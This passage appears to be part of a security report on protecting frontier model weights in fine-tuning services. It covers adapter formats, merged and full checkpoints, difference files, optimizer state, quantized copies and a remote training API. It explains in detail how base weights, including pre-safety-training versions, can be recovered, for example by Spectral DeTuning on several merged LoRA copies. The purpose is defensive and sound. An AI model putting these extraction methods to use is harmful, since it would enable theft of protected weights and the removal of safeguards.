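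The largest exposure comes from adapters that include whole layers. Hugging Face's PEFT library has a setting that trains and saves chosen layers in full alongside the adapter. Its save function can also include the embedding layers, which are tables with one row of numbers per token, and by default this is determined automatically. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, one such table has about a billion numbers. Many models use the same table for input and output, so saving one saves both. In a table used only for input, the rows for tokens that never occur in the training data receive no gradient, so without weight decay they stay identical to the base model's.

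PEFT can also train the embedding rows of selected tokens and save only those rows. This suits a researcher who wants to add a few new tokens, but anyone who listed every existing token would get the whole embedding table.

| Format | What the saved file can contain of the base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | No entries, only traces left by training |
| PiSSA | The largest r components, exactly if converted |
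| MiLoRA | The smallest r components |
| OLoRA | The first r columns |
| MiCA | Directions of the smallest r components, without sizes |
| TLoRA | Input directions derived from the weights and typical inputs |
| DoRA | Lengths of rows or columns |
| Fully saved layers | Every weight in those layers, changed slightly or not at all |

### An allow-list and a check of every tensor

A service can avoid most of these problems by limiting the formats it will produce to a short list. The list could contain only LoRA with A initialized randomly, B initialized to zero, no magnitude vector, no fully saved layers or token rows, and a rank below a fixed cap. The service should generate the starting values itself and record the random seed. In PEFT, the researcher chooses the initialization scheme with a single setting, so she could easily select PiSSA because it trains faster, without thinking about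 extracting weights.

Before a file leaves the protected zone, a program should open it and check every tensor, meaning every named block of numbers. In PEFT's usual format, an adapter for an ordinary layer has one tensor for A and one for B, so any other tensor is a reason to refuse the file. Names alone are weak evidence of what a tensor contains, because adapters have no generally agreed format, according to Hugging Face. The program also has to check that the shapes match the layer and the job's rank. This would catch a converted PiSSA adapter, whose rank is twice that of the job. Checking the rank only against the cap would miss a converted adapter that a researcher had trained at half the cap.

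The shape check would normally stop a TLoRA file too, because its ranks differ between layers. But a MiCA file would pass both checks, and so would a file that used TLoRA's starting values at the job's rank throughout. The settings file saved with the adapter doesn't reliably identify either one. According to Hugging Face, settings that affect only the starting values aren't needed to load an adapter, so someone could delete or change them. A better test is to compare the saved A with the random A the service recorded at the start. Ordinary training should leave much of the random A recognisable, whereas PiSSA, TLoRA and MiCA never use it. The comparison needs a tolerance, since long jobs at high learning rates can change A a lot, and a person would have to review borderline files.

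### The cost of allowing only ordinary LoRA

Much of the advantage first reported for PiSSA over ordinary LoRA may come from using the same learning rate for both. With that setup, Meng and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B scored 53.1% with PiSSA and 42.3% with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues found the variants nearly equal once each had its own rate. In one of their tests, on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the best rates for PiSSA and LoRA differed by a factor of ten.

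Kim and Park again report a large gap, with 53.9% for PiSSA, 44.8% for ordinary LoRA and 56.6% for their own scheme, which also starts from W0. They say they chose the best learning rate for each method, but they used the same rate for LoRA, PiSSA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so Kim and Park may have undertrained their ordinary LoRA adapters.

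The advantage also seems to shrink on newer models. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for all methods and found PiSSA 4.6 points ahead of LoRA on GSM8K with Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3.1 8B, both scored about 75.7%.

PiSSA may also make a model forget more of some earlier knowledge than LoRA does. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, trained adapters of rank 896 on a small Qwen model with a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. PiSSA fitted the training mixture better than LoRA (4.29 against 4.77) but did worse on wiki text of the kind used in pretraining (21.6 against 19.6). However, PiSSA did better than LoRA on code, and its figures average only two runs.

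Kim and Park's results are the main reason to doubt that a service could allow only ordinary LoRA without much loss to researchers. A developer could answer this by running the comparison inside the service, with a separate learning-rate search for each method, and releasing only the scores.

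## Merged checkpoints and the recovery of the base weights

A service that trains only adapters can still expose the whole model if it adds the trained adapter to the base weights before saving. The resulting merged checkpoint, W' = W0 + sBA, is a full-size file with the same layout as the base model. Restricting the adapter's format then no longer protects the base weights, because W0 is part of the sum.

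### Why services merge adapters

A layer with a separate adapter computes the sum of W0x and sB(Ax). At low ranks this adds very little arithmetic, but the serving software must support adapters and find the right one for each request. After merging, the layer multiplies its input by a single matrix again. *PGSB* (2026), a paper on combining fine-tuned models, gives the usual reasons for merging: the model keeps its architecture and responds with no added delay. Any software that runs the base model can run the merged one.

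Merged checkpoints take up much more storage than adapters. If the base has a trillion weights at two bytes each, a hundred merged fine-tunes take up 200 terabytes. A hundred rank-32 adapters for matrices 8,192 wide take up about 1.6 terabytes, and they can share one loaded copy of the base. Merging therefore suits a tuned model with heavy traffic, or a researcher who wants a plain file that works with other tools.

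### What one merged copy gives its holder

Anyone who holds one merged checkpoint has a working model about as capable as the base, and can run it, study it and train it further without any attack. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the change from training in a fine-tuned image-recognition model was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights.

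Layers that the adapter did not change contain the exact base weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, adapted only the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, an open language model. The feed-forward matrices, which hold most of its weights, were therefore unchanged in every merged copy. Someone with two merged copies can find such layers by checking which ones are identical.

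A merged checkpoint needs the same protection as the base model, because a single copy hides only the exact base weights in the adapted layers. Anyone who also has the adapter can recover those weights. Horwitz and colleagues showed that they can also be recovered without the adapter, from several merged checkpoints of the same base.

### How several copies reveal the base

Their method, Spectral DeTuning, assumes an attacker who has n merged copies of one base model but neither the base nor any of the adapters. For each weight matrix he looks for one shared matrix W, and a low-rank change M_i for each copy, that together reproduce all the copies:

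minimise Σ ‖W'_i − (W + M_i)‖², with the rank of every M_i at most r.

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries, and Σ sums over the n copies. With one copy, solving the problem does not help recover the base weights, because W = W'_1 with a change of zero fits perfectly.

Two fine-tuned copies narrow down the possible base weights but don't determine them. Suppose the base matrix has the rows (3, 1, 0), (2, 5, 4) and (1, 0, 6), and each fine-tune changes one entry, which is a change of rank 1. The first copy has a 4 in place of the 3, and the second has a 7 in place of the 5. These copies are consistent with the true base, but also with a base that has 4 and 7 in those places, from which the first job lowered the 7 to 5 and the second lowered the 4 to 3. The attacker can't even be sure of the 1 in the first row, on which both copies agree. If the base had a 10 there, the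 first copy would differ from it only in the first row and the second only in the second column, and a change confined to one row or column also has rank 1.

A third copy has a 9 in place of the 6. It differs from the true base in one entry, a change of rank 1. It differs from the base that has 4 and 7 in three entries that share no row or column, a change of rank 3. Its difference from the base that has the 10 has rank 2, so only the true base remains a candidate.

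Real fine-tunes change every entry of a matrix, so the attacker can't compare the copies entry by entry, but the same logic applies to directions. If two rank-r changes have no directions in common, the two copies leave 2r² numbers per matrix undetermined, which is 2,048 at rank 32. A third copy with its own separate directions determines them all. Three copies are therefore enough in theory, but in practice fine-tunes of one model tend to overlap, and the attacker can't distinguish a change that all the copies share from the base itself. Each extra copy makes such a shared change less likely.

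The attacker starts with the average of the copies as his first guess at W. He estimates the change in each copy by subtracting the guess from it and using singular value decomposition to keep only the r largest components of the difference. He then subtracts these estimates from the copies, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats these steps a few hundred times.

Each step has an exact formula, and the attacker needs no training data and never runs the model. He can work on each matrix separately, so the job splits easily across machines. Horwitz and colleagues report recovering Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The adapted matrices hold about 1.3 billion weights, so at the same speed a trillion weights would take two to three days, and the computing required would not protect a frontier model.

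### How well the attack worked

Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 LoRA fine-tunes of each of three open models: ViT, which classifies images, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates them, and Mistral-7B. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public marketplace, where users had trained them for styles such as pastry, lava and dragons. The researchers trained the Mistral fine-tunes in two stages, first on example conversations and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. For each test, they ran the attack on ten random subsets of the fine-tunes and averaged the results.

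The table gives the error of the recovered weights. One baseline uses a single merged copy unchanged, and the other averages the copies.

| Base model | Rank | Copies | One copy | Average of copies | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
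| Mistral-7B, DPO | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

These numbers are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error, so each decrease of one means a tenfold smaller squared error. For ViT, a typical weight is off by about 0.005 at a score of −4.6 and by about 0.00000001 at −15.9. Averaging the copies helps very little, because it shrinks the changes without removing them.

Horwitz and colleagues take the logarithm of each layer's mean squared error before averaging, so that a few badly recovered layers don't dominate the result. This makes the attack look somewhat better. In one Stable Diffusion run, Spectral DeTuning scored −17.6 and the average of the copies scored −7.4, which suggests a ten-billion-fold improvement. The plain mean squared error improved only about 45-fold, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, because a few layers had not converged.

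Judging by the outputs, those layers did not spoil the recovered models. On a standard measure of the perceived difference between two images, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's, while those from the fine-tuned copies scored 0.514. The recovered Mistral models also gave answers much closer to the original's than the fine-tuned copies did. However, results for the conversation-trained models varied widely between runs, so twelve copies may not always be enough.

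Mistral probably needed more copies than the image models because its adapters had a higher rank and its 15 fine-tunes were trained on random 80% samples of the same dataset, so their changes must have overlapped more than those for pastry and lava. The scores are not comparable across models. The DPO models have the lowest error in the table, but their outputs matched the original model's only once the attack had eight copies.

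The rank matters more than the table shows. In one series of attacks on ViT with five copies, the error was −15.6 at rank 8, −13.5 at rank 16 and −4.8 at rank 32, the last about as bad as doing nothing. High ranks slow the search, so Horwitz and colleagues started it at rank 1 and doubled the rank whenever progress stalled. With this schedule, more than 95% of Stable Diffusion's layers reached an error of −16 or lower, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

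A developer could not rely on high ranks for protection, though. Rank 32 is about 4% of the width of ViT's matrices, which are 768 wide, but 0.4% of the width of a matrix 8,192 wide. The smaller percentage probably makes the attacker's task easier.

### Copies of different ranks and from different models

The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two merged copies is M_i − M_j, since the shared base cancels, and its rank is at most r_i + r_j. Suppose the differences between three copies have ranks 40, 72 and 96. If the changes don't overlap, then r_1 + r_2 = 40, r_1 + r_3 = 72 and r_2 + r_3 = 96, so the ranks are 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues looked for the smallest ranks that fit all the pairs and found the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations they tested.

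They then attacked six Stable Diffusion fine-tunes with ranks from 8 to 100. The error was −14.5, somewhat worse than with equal ranks but far better than the −7.0 from averaging.

The same subtraction shows when one copy comes from a different base, because its difference from every other copy has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues put a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among fine-tunes of version 1.5 and could pick it out at once. A thief who found a store of unlabelled merged checkpoints could therefore sort them by base model before attacking each group.

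### Limits of the attack and attempts to block it

Spectral DeTuning works only on merged weights of LoRA models, because it relies on every copy differing from the base by a low-rank change. That assumption fails after full fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), citing earlier measurements, describes full fine-tuning as changing the weights at a higher effective rank. Horwitz and colleagues left that case open and called it probably the hardest. No later work appears to have extended the attack to it.

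Rounding also makes the attack harder, but it doesn't make merged files safe. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a two-byte format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. After rounding, the changes are no longer exactly low-rank, so the method would probably lose precision. But if the base uses the same format, a change of less than half the gap rounds back to the base weight. In the DPO fine-tunes of Mistral, a typical change was about 0.00001, so many weights in a two-byte merged copy would equal the original ones. With several copies, an attacker could take the most common value for each weight.

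In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against Spectral DeTuning. They hoped that someone would find a way to train models so that the attack needed an impractical number of copies. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that a form of weight encryption resisted the attack in their tests, but they do not prove that recovery is impossible.

Researchers have also built defences against merging several copies into one model with all their skills. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (2025) explains that merging works because fine-tunes of one base lie so close together that the models on the straight line between them also perform well. To prevent merging, *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) proposes rearranging a model's parameters without altering what it computes. For example, a developer can shuffle the rows of the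 first matrix in a feed-forward block and the columns of the second in the same order without changing the block's output.

Shuffling would also disrupt Spectral DeTuning if each copy had its own secret order. The copies would then no longer share one matrix, and their differences would have full rank. Using the same order for every copy would not help, because the attacker would recover a shuffled base that works as well as the original.

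Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the base model can undo such defences. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the attacker can match each shuffled row to the most similar row of the base. The researchers tested this by combining models for eight image-recognition tasks. The combined model's average accuracy was 67.2% with no defence, 5.5% with the defence from *Disrupting Model Merging*, and 66.4% after they undid it.

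Someone who steals a merged copy of a secret model doesn't have the base weights, but another merged copy would probably work as a reference, since it is almost the same as the base. Guo and colleagues also propose a counter-defence that pushes the attention weights away from the base during training, which makes the two harder to match. None of these schemes would stop the thief from running a single copy, because they are all designed to leave the model's behaviour intact.

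### What the exact base weights add

A single merged copy is already nearly the base model, so recovering the exact weights matters mainly when the two differ in something the developer cares about. Horwitz and colleagues had safety training in mind. Developers usually keep the version from before this training private because it may answer dangerous requests that the later version refuses. In the DPO experiment by Horwitz and colleagues, the attack largely restored the pre-DPO version of Mistral. A thief could also train the safeguards away, but this requires suitable data and may damage the model's other abilities.

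The attack recovers the model from which the copies branched. If a service fine-tunes a model that has already had safety training, the merged copies share that safer model's weights, and the earlier version stays hidden. The risk arises when a team compares several ways of safety-training one raw model and saves a merged checkpoint from each attempt. Together, these checkpoints may reveal the raw model even if each one refuses dangerous requests. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model after aligning each with LoRA, but a research group could easily produce such a set internally.

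An attacker who recovers W exactly can subtract it from each merged checkpoint to get that job's change to the weights, which is equivalent to having its adapter. He can then combine the changes in any proportions. He also has the base model that the membership tests of Ran and colleagues require. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes a way to estimate from LoRA weights how many images someone used to fine-tune an image generator, so even the size of a training set may not stay private.

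The recovered base could also make a leak harder to trace. An investigator who found a stolen merged checkpoint could compare it with the service's records and identify the job that produced it. A base recovered from eight such files would contain almost none of their individual changes, so the investigator could no longer trace it to any one of them.

A service can easily avoid all this by merging only in memory. It loads the base, adds the adapter when it starts serving the tuned model, and discards the merged weights when it stops. The researcher gets the speed of a merged model through a handle, and the only new file in storage is the adapter.

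## Full checkpoints, difference files and smaller copies

Some research requires training every weight, such as continued training on more new text than an adapter can learn. This produces a full fine-tuned checkpoint, a file with the same size and layout as the base model. The attack on merged LoRA copies does not work on such files, but a thief has little need for it, since one full checkpoint can usually do nearly everything the base model can.

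### How far training moves the weights

A simple measure of the change is the relative distance, ‖W − W0‖ / ‖W0‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0.01 means the change is a hundredth the size of the weights. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports this distance for eight open models whose developers published both the base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

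| Model | Relative distance from the base |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 |

The preprint has a single author and some inconsistencies. Another of its tables gives 0.016 for Mistral, and the abstract puts every distance below 0.13. Other measurements are broadly consistent with its results, though. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found distances of at most 8% for two older pairs of models. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuned weights are much closer to the pretrained weights than two random starting points are to each other.

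The distances are small because Adam moves each weight by only about the learning rate per step. A thousand steps at a rate of 0.000001 move a weight by at most about 0.001, and by much less if the steps point in different directions. Full fine-tuning still changes a model more than LoRA does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compared the two on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and after 256 steps full fine-tuning had moved the weights 250 times as far from the original as LoRA had.

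Rounding each weight to two bytes then erases many of the changes. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in open models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, 47% to 86% of the weights stayed the same, to within 0.00001, after reinforcement learning, and 2% to 60% did after supervised training. A checkpoint from a reinforcement-learning job can therefore contain most of the base weights exactly, although nothing in the file marks which ones.

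Several such checkpoints would help an attacker find the base weights, because he could take the most common value at each position, as with merged copies. If three jobs each change a random quarter of the weights, at least two files keep the base value at about 84% of positions. Real jobs probably change many of the same positions, which would lower the figure. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large model.

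The similarity between fine-tuned weights and base weights also helps investigators, because a developer could probably recognise a stolen fine-tune of its own model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared statistical fingerprints of the weights and found a similarity of 0.997 or higher between base models and their fine-tuned versions.

However, a large distance doesn't make a file safe to release. Versions of Qwen2.5 that went through long further training on code or mathematics were at relative distances of 0.3 or more and are still capable models. Wang also shuffled one Qwen block (one of the model's repeated layers) as some defences against merging do, without changing its output. This cut the cosine similarity between the block's feed-forward weights and those of the instruction-tuned version from about 1, which means they point in almost the same direction, to 0.002. A service that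 released any checkpoint far enough from the base would also release a checkpoint shuffled this way.

### What the tuned model can still do

Fine-tuning rarely reduces a language model's general ability by much. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Wang found that the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and the two larger Qwen models scored about the same as their base models or up to 2 points lower. The tuned Gemma and Llama 3.2 models scored 5 to 9 points higher than their base models.

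In another test, Wang replaced blocks of the tuned models with the corresponding blocks of the base. Qwen2.5 7B went from 72.9% to 74.1% on MMLU with all 28 blocks replaced, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.7% to 65.0%. Mistral 7B lost more on a set of science questions, falling from 59.3% to 51.7%. The blocks were mostly interchangeable, though the samples were small, so a difference of a point or two means little.

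Two papers on models' behaviour and inner workings also found similarities between models before and after fine-tuning. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that training on a specialist subject left the patterns of active neurons nearly unchanged. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a compact profile of a model's behaviour. The profile of an 8-billion-weight Llama model kept its overall pattern after full fine-tuning on up to 10,000 mathematics problems.

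*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) found, however, that image models trained further on one dataset often became worse at recognising images from others. A developer could not rely on these losses for protection, because they are accidental and researchers try to avoid them. A full checkpoint needs the same protection as the base model, even if nobody can compute W0 from it.

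### When the checkpoint is more dangerous than the released model

A team that measures dangerous capabilities needs a version of the model that does not refuse to help with tasks such as building a weapon, because a refusal would look like inability. The team may also train the model on solved examples of the dangerous task, so that the score reflects the most an attacker could get the model to do.

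A thief who steals this test version does not have to train away the refusals and may get abilities that the public model does not show. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has each organisation choose the capability thresholds above which a model needs the standard's protection, so a test version could cross a threshold that the released model does not.

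A service could ask researchers to declare jobs that are meant to weaken a model's refusals, then restrict who may run the tuned model and set a date for deleting it. Some jobs weaken refusals by accident and would go undeclared, so the service should also test each tuned model with a fixed set of dangerous requests before deciding where to store the file.

### Difference files

A difference file records only what fine-tuning changed, D = W − W0. Stored as a plain table, it takes up as much space as the model. Software usually can't compress it into an adapter without losing accuracy. When Wang approximated the changes in three Qwen models with low-rank matrices, getting within 5% of the original changes took about 20% more numbers than storing the whole block.

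A difference file can be much smaller than a full checkpoint if few weights have changed. During reinforcement learning, the machines that train the model must keep sending updated weights to the machines that generate text with it. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that only about 0.6% of the two-byte weights in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model changed at each step, so they sent only the positions and new values of those weights. For a model with 671 billion weights, they estimate 31 gigabytes per update instead of 1,342. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also found about 99% of weights unchanged per step, across three families of smaller models. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports compressed difference files of 2.5 to 2.9 gigabytes for a model whose full checkpoint takes 44.5.

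These update files are riskier than they look because they contain actual weights. If training moves a base weight from 0.30 to 0.31, a subtracted difference contains 0.01, but a list of new values contains 0.31. One update reveals less than 1% of the model, but a whole run sends hundreds of them, and Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning ends up changing 14% to 53% of the weights. Someone who collected every update would have at least that share of the finished model without seeing the base.

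The saving also disappears when the file covers a whole job. Each changed weight takes six bytes, four for its position and two for its value, so an uncompressed file is larger than the full checkpoint once more than a third of the weights have changed.

Another format stores the bitwise XOR of the two models, which is 0 where their bits agree and 1 where they differ. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) cut the storage for 1,742 public models by 49.5% by compressing the resulting runs of zeros and removing duplicate tensors (*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*). To someone without the base model, an XOR file shows which bits changed but not their values, so it exposes less of the weights than a list of new values.

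A subtracted difference can contain a faint copy of the base, because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay rate λ, a weight that receives no gradient follows

w ← (1 − ηλ)w,

and after T steps it has changed by about −ηλT × w. If η is 0.0001, λ is 0.1 and T is 1,000, that is −1% of its original value. Most weights also move in response to the data, which hides this part. But the rows for unused tokens in an input-only table receive no gradient. Multiplying such a row of the difference file by −100 would then give the base weights to within about 1%. Many training recipes leave these tables out of weight decay, and rounding blurs the result at gentler settings, but a service should check before it releases such a file.

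Like an adapter, a difference file does not run on its own. Someone who also has the base can rebuild the tuned model, and Hu, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that their rebuilt weights matched the trainer's bit for bit. Someone who instead has the matching fine-tuned checkpoint can subtract the difference to get the base, and can then use every other difference file made from that base. Several difference files alone don't allow this, because subtracting one from another cancels out the base (D1 − D2 = W1 − W2).

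A difference file may also work on another fine-tune of the same base. Adding D1 to a second checkpoint gives W0 + D1 + D2, a model that may have both sets of skills. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, describe such weighted sums as the usual way to combine fine-tuned models, though the merged model still performs worse than the separate ones. In their tests on nine image tasks, a little further training on held-out data raised the merged model's accuracy by 9 to 20 points. Merging works less well after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that every standard method of merging two models trained this way lowered their accuracy on school mathematics.

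A service that gives out difference files should therefore prevent recipients from accessing any full checkpoint from the same base, including old ones.

### The optimizer's state

A job that may have to resume saves more than the model. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. With the usual constants, each step updates them as

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

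Training software usually also keeps a four-byte copy of the weights, because most steps are too small to change two-byte numbers. In tests by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, over 99% of the four-byte weights changed at each step. For a trillion weights, the two averages and the four-byte copy take up 12 terabytes at four bytes per number, on top of the 2 terabytes for the two-byte model.

Some programs save the more precise copy of the weights in the optimizer's state. A service that withheld the model file but released the optimizer file could therefore give away the weights in better precision than the checkpoint. Even when the program stores that copy separately from the optimizer's state, a saved bundle normally includes the weights, because training can't resume from the optimizer's averages alone.

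Adam's running averages contain much more information about the training than an adapter does, though they are not weights. LoRA keeps only a narrow projection of each gradient, while m, the gradient average, covers every entry over roughly the last ten steps. It mixes activations and error signals from the most recent batches of data. The average of squared gradients covers about a thousand steps and shows which weights the loss depends on most, which could help someone decide what to cut from a stolen model. Some versions of Adam add weight decay to the gradient itself, so m also contains a small multiple of the weights.

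An adapter job is much easier to handle because its optimizer state covers only the adapter. For a full fine-tune, the service should protect the optimizer state as strongly as the base weights and delete it once nobody intends to resume the job.

### Quantized, pruned and distilled copies

Quantization can make a copy much smaller by rounding each weight to fewer bits. Wang gives 3.5 gigabytes for a four-bit copy of a 7-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, the same model takes about 14 gigabytes. A trillion weights at four bits each take half a terabyte. Rounding destroys the exact values, but the copy still runs, and its holder can train an adapter on top of it.

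People's use of quantized copies suggests that they keep most of the base model's ability. According to Wang, Lan and colleagues, the two main file formats on Hugging Face make up over 90% of its storage, and one of them, GGUF, exists for quantized models. Quantizing to eight bits usually reduces quality only a little, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. No frontier developer appears to have published how its model's scores on dangerous-capability tests change with the number of bits. Until one does, the safe assumption is that an eight-bit or four-bit copy is as valuable to a thief as the base. A cap on outgoing data also has to be low enough to guard against theft of the smallest useful copy, which could be transferred in a quarter of the time the full file needs.

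Pruning removes weights or sets them to zero, and the weights that remain may be exact base weights. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* adapted language models to new tasks just by choosing which pretrained weights to set to zero. Removing half of a trillion weights shrinks the copy from 2 terabytes to about 1.1, including one bit per original weight to record which ones remain. Two copies pruned in different ways would together contain more of the base than either does alone. The pruned model's ability depends on how much was removed and whether it was retrained afterwards, so the share of weights removed is a poor measure of the risk.

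A distilled copy may contain none of the base model's weights. The developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the larger one's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained small open models on text written by its reasoning model R1. One began as a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues found that 2.8% of them kept their Qwen values. The rest changed during training on R1's text, and none were copied from R1. Such a student is much weaker than the original but can pick up a good part of a specific skill. Anyone with enough of the large model's outputs could train a similar one, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count outputs usable for distillation among the assets to protect. Securing the student would achieve little unless the training text were secured too.

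To decide whether a copy still needs the base model's protection, a developer can fine-tune it to bring out its abilities, as a thief would, then run its own dangerous-capability tests on the result and compare the scores with those of the best open-weight models. If the copy does no better than a model anyone can download, stealing it would gain an attacker little, and it could run outside the weight enclave, the isolated zone where the SL5 draft keeps the most sensitive models. A student model a hundredth of the base's size will often qualify, but an eight-bit copy of a new frontier model almost certainly won't. The developer would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because open models and methods of getting more out of small models both improve.

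## Custom loss functions sent through a fixed set of calls

A researcher can train a model with her own loss function without sending the function to the machines that hold the weights. In Tinker, the training loop runs on her computer and calls a few fixed operations on Thinking Machines' servers. Tinker began as a private beta for open-weight models in October 2025, as InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reported, and became generally available in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The company documents the interface in enough detail to work out what a closed model would reveal through the same calls.

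### The loop and the calls

The researcher writes an ordinary program that needs no graphics processors. It contains her data, her loss function and any environment in which the model practises, according to Thinking Machines' overview page, *Tinker*. The servers hold the base model and her adapter, which the program reaches through a few calls.

| Call | The researcher sends | The service returns |
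|---|---|---|
| forward_backward | Tokens, the target tokens to predict, and a weight or score for each | The loss and a logprob for each target token |
| optim_step | The learning rate and other Adam settings | A confirmation |
| sample | A prompt and sampling settings | Generated text, and logprobs on request |
| save | A name | A path to the stored adapter |
| load | A path | A confirmation |

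One training step consists of forward_backward, which computes the gradients for the adapter, and optim_step, which applies them. If the program calls forward_backward several times before optim_step, the gradients add up. Tinker's *TrainingClient* reference page lists gradients among the results of forward_backward. However, Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* mentions only outputs such as logprobs, and the company's *Tinker Documentation* describes the gradients as accumulating in the optimizer's state on the server. A developer who copied this design for a closed model would need to keep the gradients on the server.

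Thinking Machines offers seven built-in losses, up from three in November 2025, and the researcher selects one by name. Most are for reinforcement learning, and with these, too, her own code stays off the server. She samples answers from the model, scores them with her own reward function, and sends back the tokens, their logprobs and a number for how much better than average each answer was. The reward function can be as complicated as she likes, because the server receives only its scores.

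Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this a cleverer way to divide the work than having a service take a customer's data and do the training itself. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, he estimated that users keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm while avoiding about 90% of the trouble of running the infrastructure.

### A custom loss in two passes

The built-in losses don't cover every idea a researcher may want to try. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how she can use any differentiable function of the logprobs:

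1. Her program sends the tokens to the server.
2. The server runs the model forward and returns a logprob for each target token.
3. Her machine computes the loss from these logprobs, and then the derivative of the loss with respect to each one.
4. Her program sends the derivatives back as weights on the tokens.
5. The server runs the model again with a simple weighted loss and computes the gradients for the adapter.

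This gives the right gradient because of the chain rule. Let l₁ to lₙ be the logprobs, L her loss and θ any number in the adapter. A change in θ affects L only by changing the logprobs, so

∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂lᵢ) × (∂lᵢ/∂θ).

Her machine can compute the first factor in each term, ∂L/∂lᵢ, because it has the logprobs and the loss function. Only the server can compute the second, ∂lᵢ/∂θ, because it depends on the model. She sends the server the value of each ∂L/∂lᵢ, written gᵢ. The server then uses the substitute loss S = Σ gᵢlᵢ, treating each gᵢ as a fixed number. The gradient of this loss is ∂S/∂θ = Σ gᵢ × (∂lᵢ/∂θ), which equals ∂L/∂θ.

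Suppose the server returns the logprobs −1.0 and −0.5, and the researcher wants the two to be equal. Her loss is (l₁ − l₂)², which is (−0.5)² = 0.25. Its derivatives are 2(l₁ − l₂) = −1 for l₁ and −2(l₁ − l₂) = +1 for l₂. The substitute loss is therefore −l₁ + l₂, which equals 0.5 rather than 0.25 but has the same gradient at these logprobs.

To check this, suppose that raising some adapter weight raises l₁ at a rate of 0.2 and l₂ at a rate of 0.1. The substitute loss then has a gradient of −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. Raising the weight by 0.01 moves the logprobs to −0.998 and −0.499, and the real loss falls from 0.25 to 0.249001. This drop of about 0.001 is 0.1 times the change in the weight, which matches the gradient of the substitute loss.

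The server can run this second pass with its ordinary supervised loss. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* defines that loss as −Σ wᵢlᵢ, so her program sends weights of +1 and −1, the negatives of the derivatives. Training then raises the first logprob and lowers the second, as she wanted. Tinkex's *Custom Loss Training*, the guide to an independent version of the client library, describes the same method.

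The equality holds only at the current adapter weights, so the program has to fetch new logprobs after every update. It also requires both passes to compute the same logprobs. With dropout, the second pass would produce slightly different logprobs from those used to calculate the derivatives.

The method also works for losses that compare several texts, such as direct preference optimization, which compares the logprobs of a better and a worse answer. The researcher can also specify several target tokens at one position, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question, and train the model to prefer the right one.

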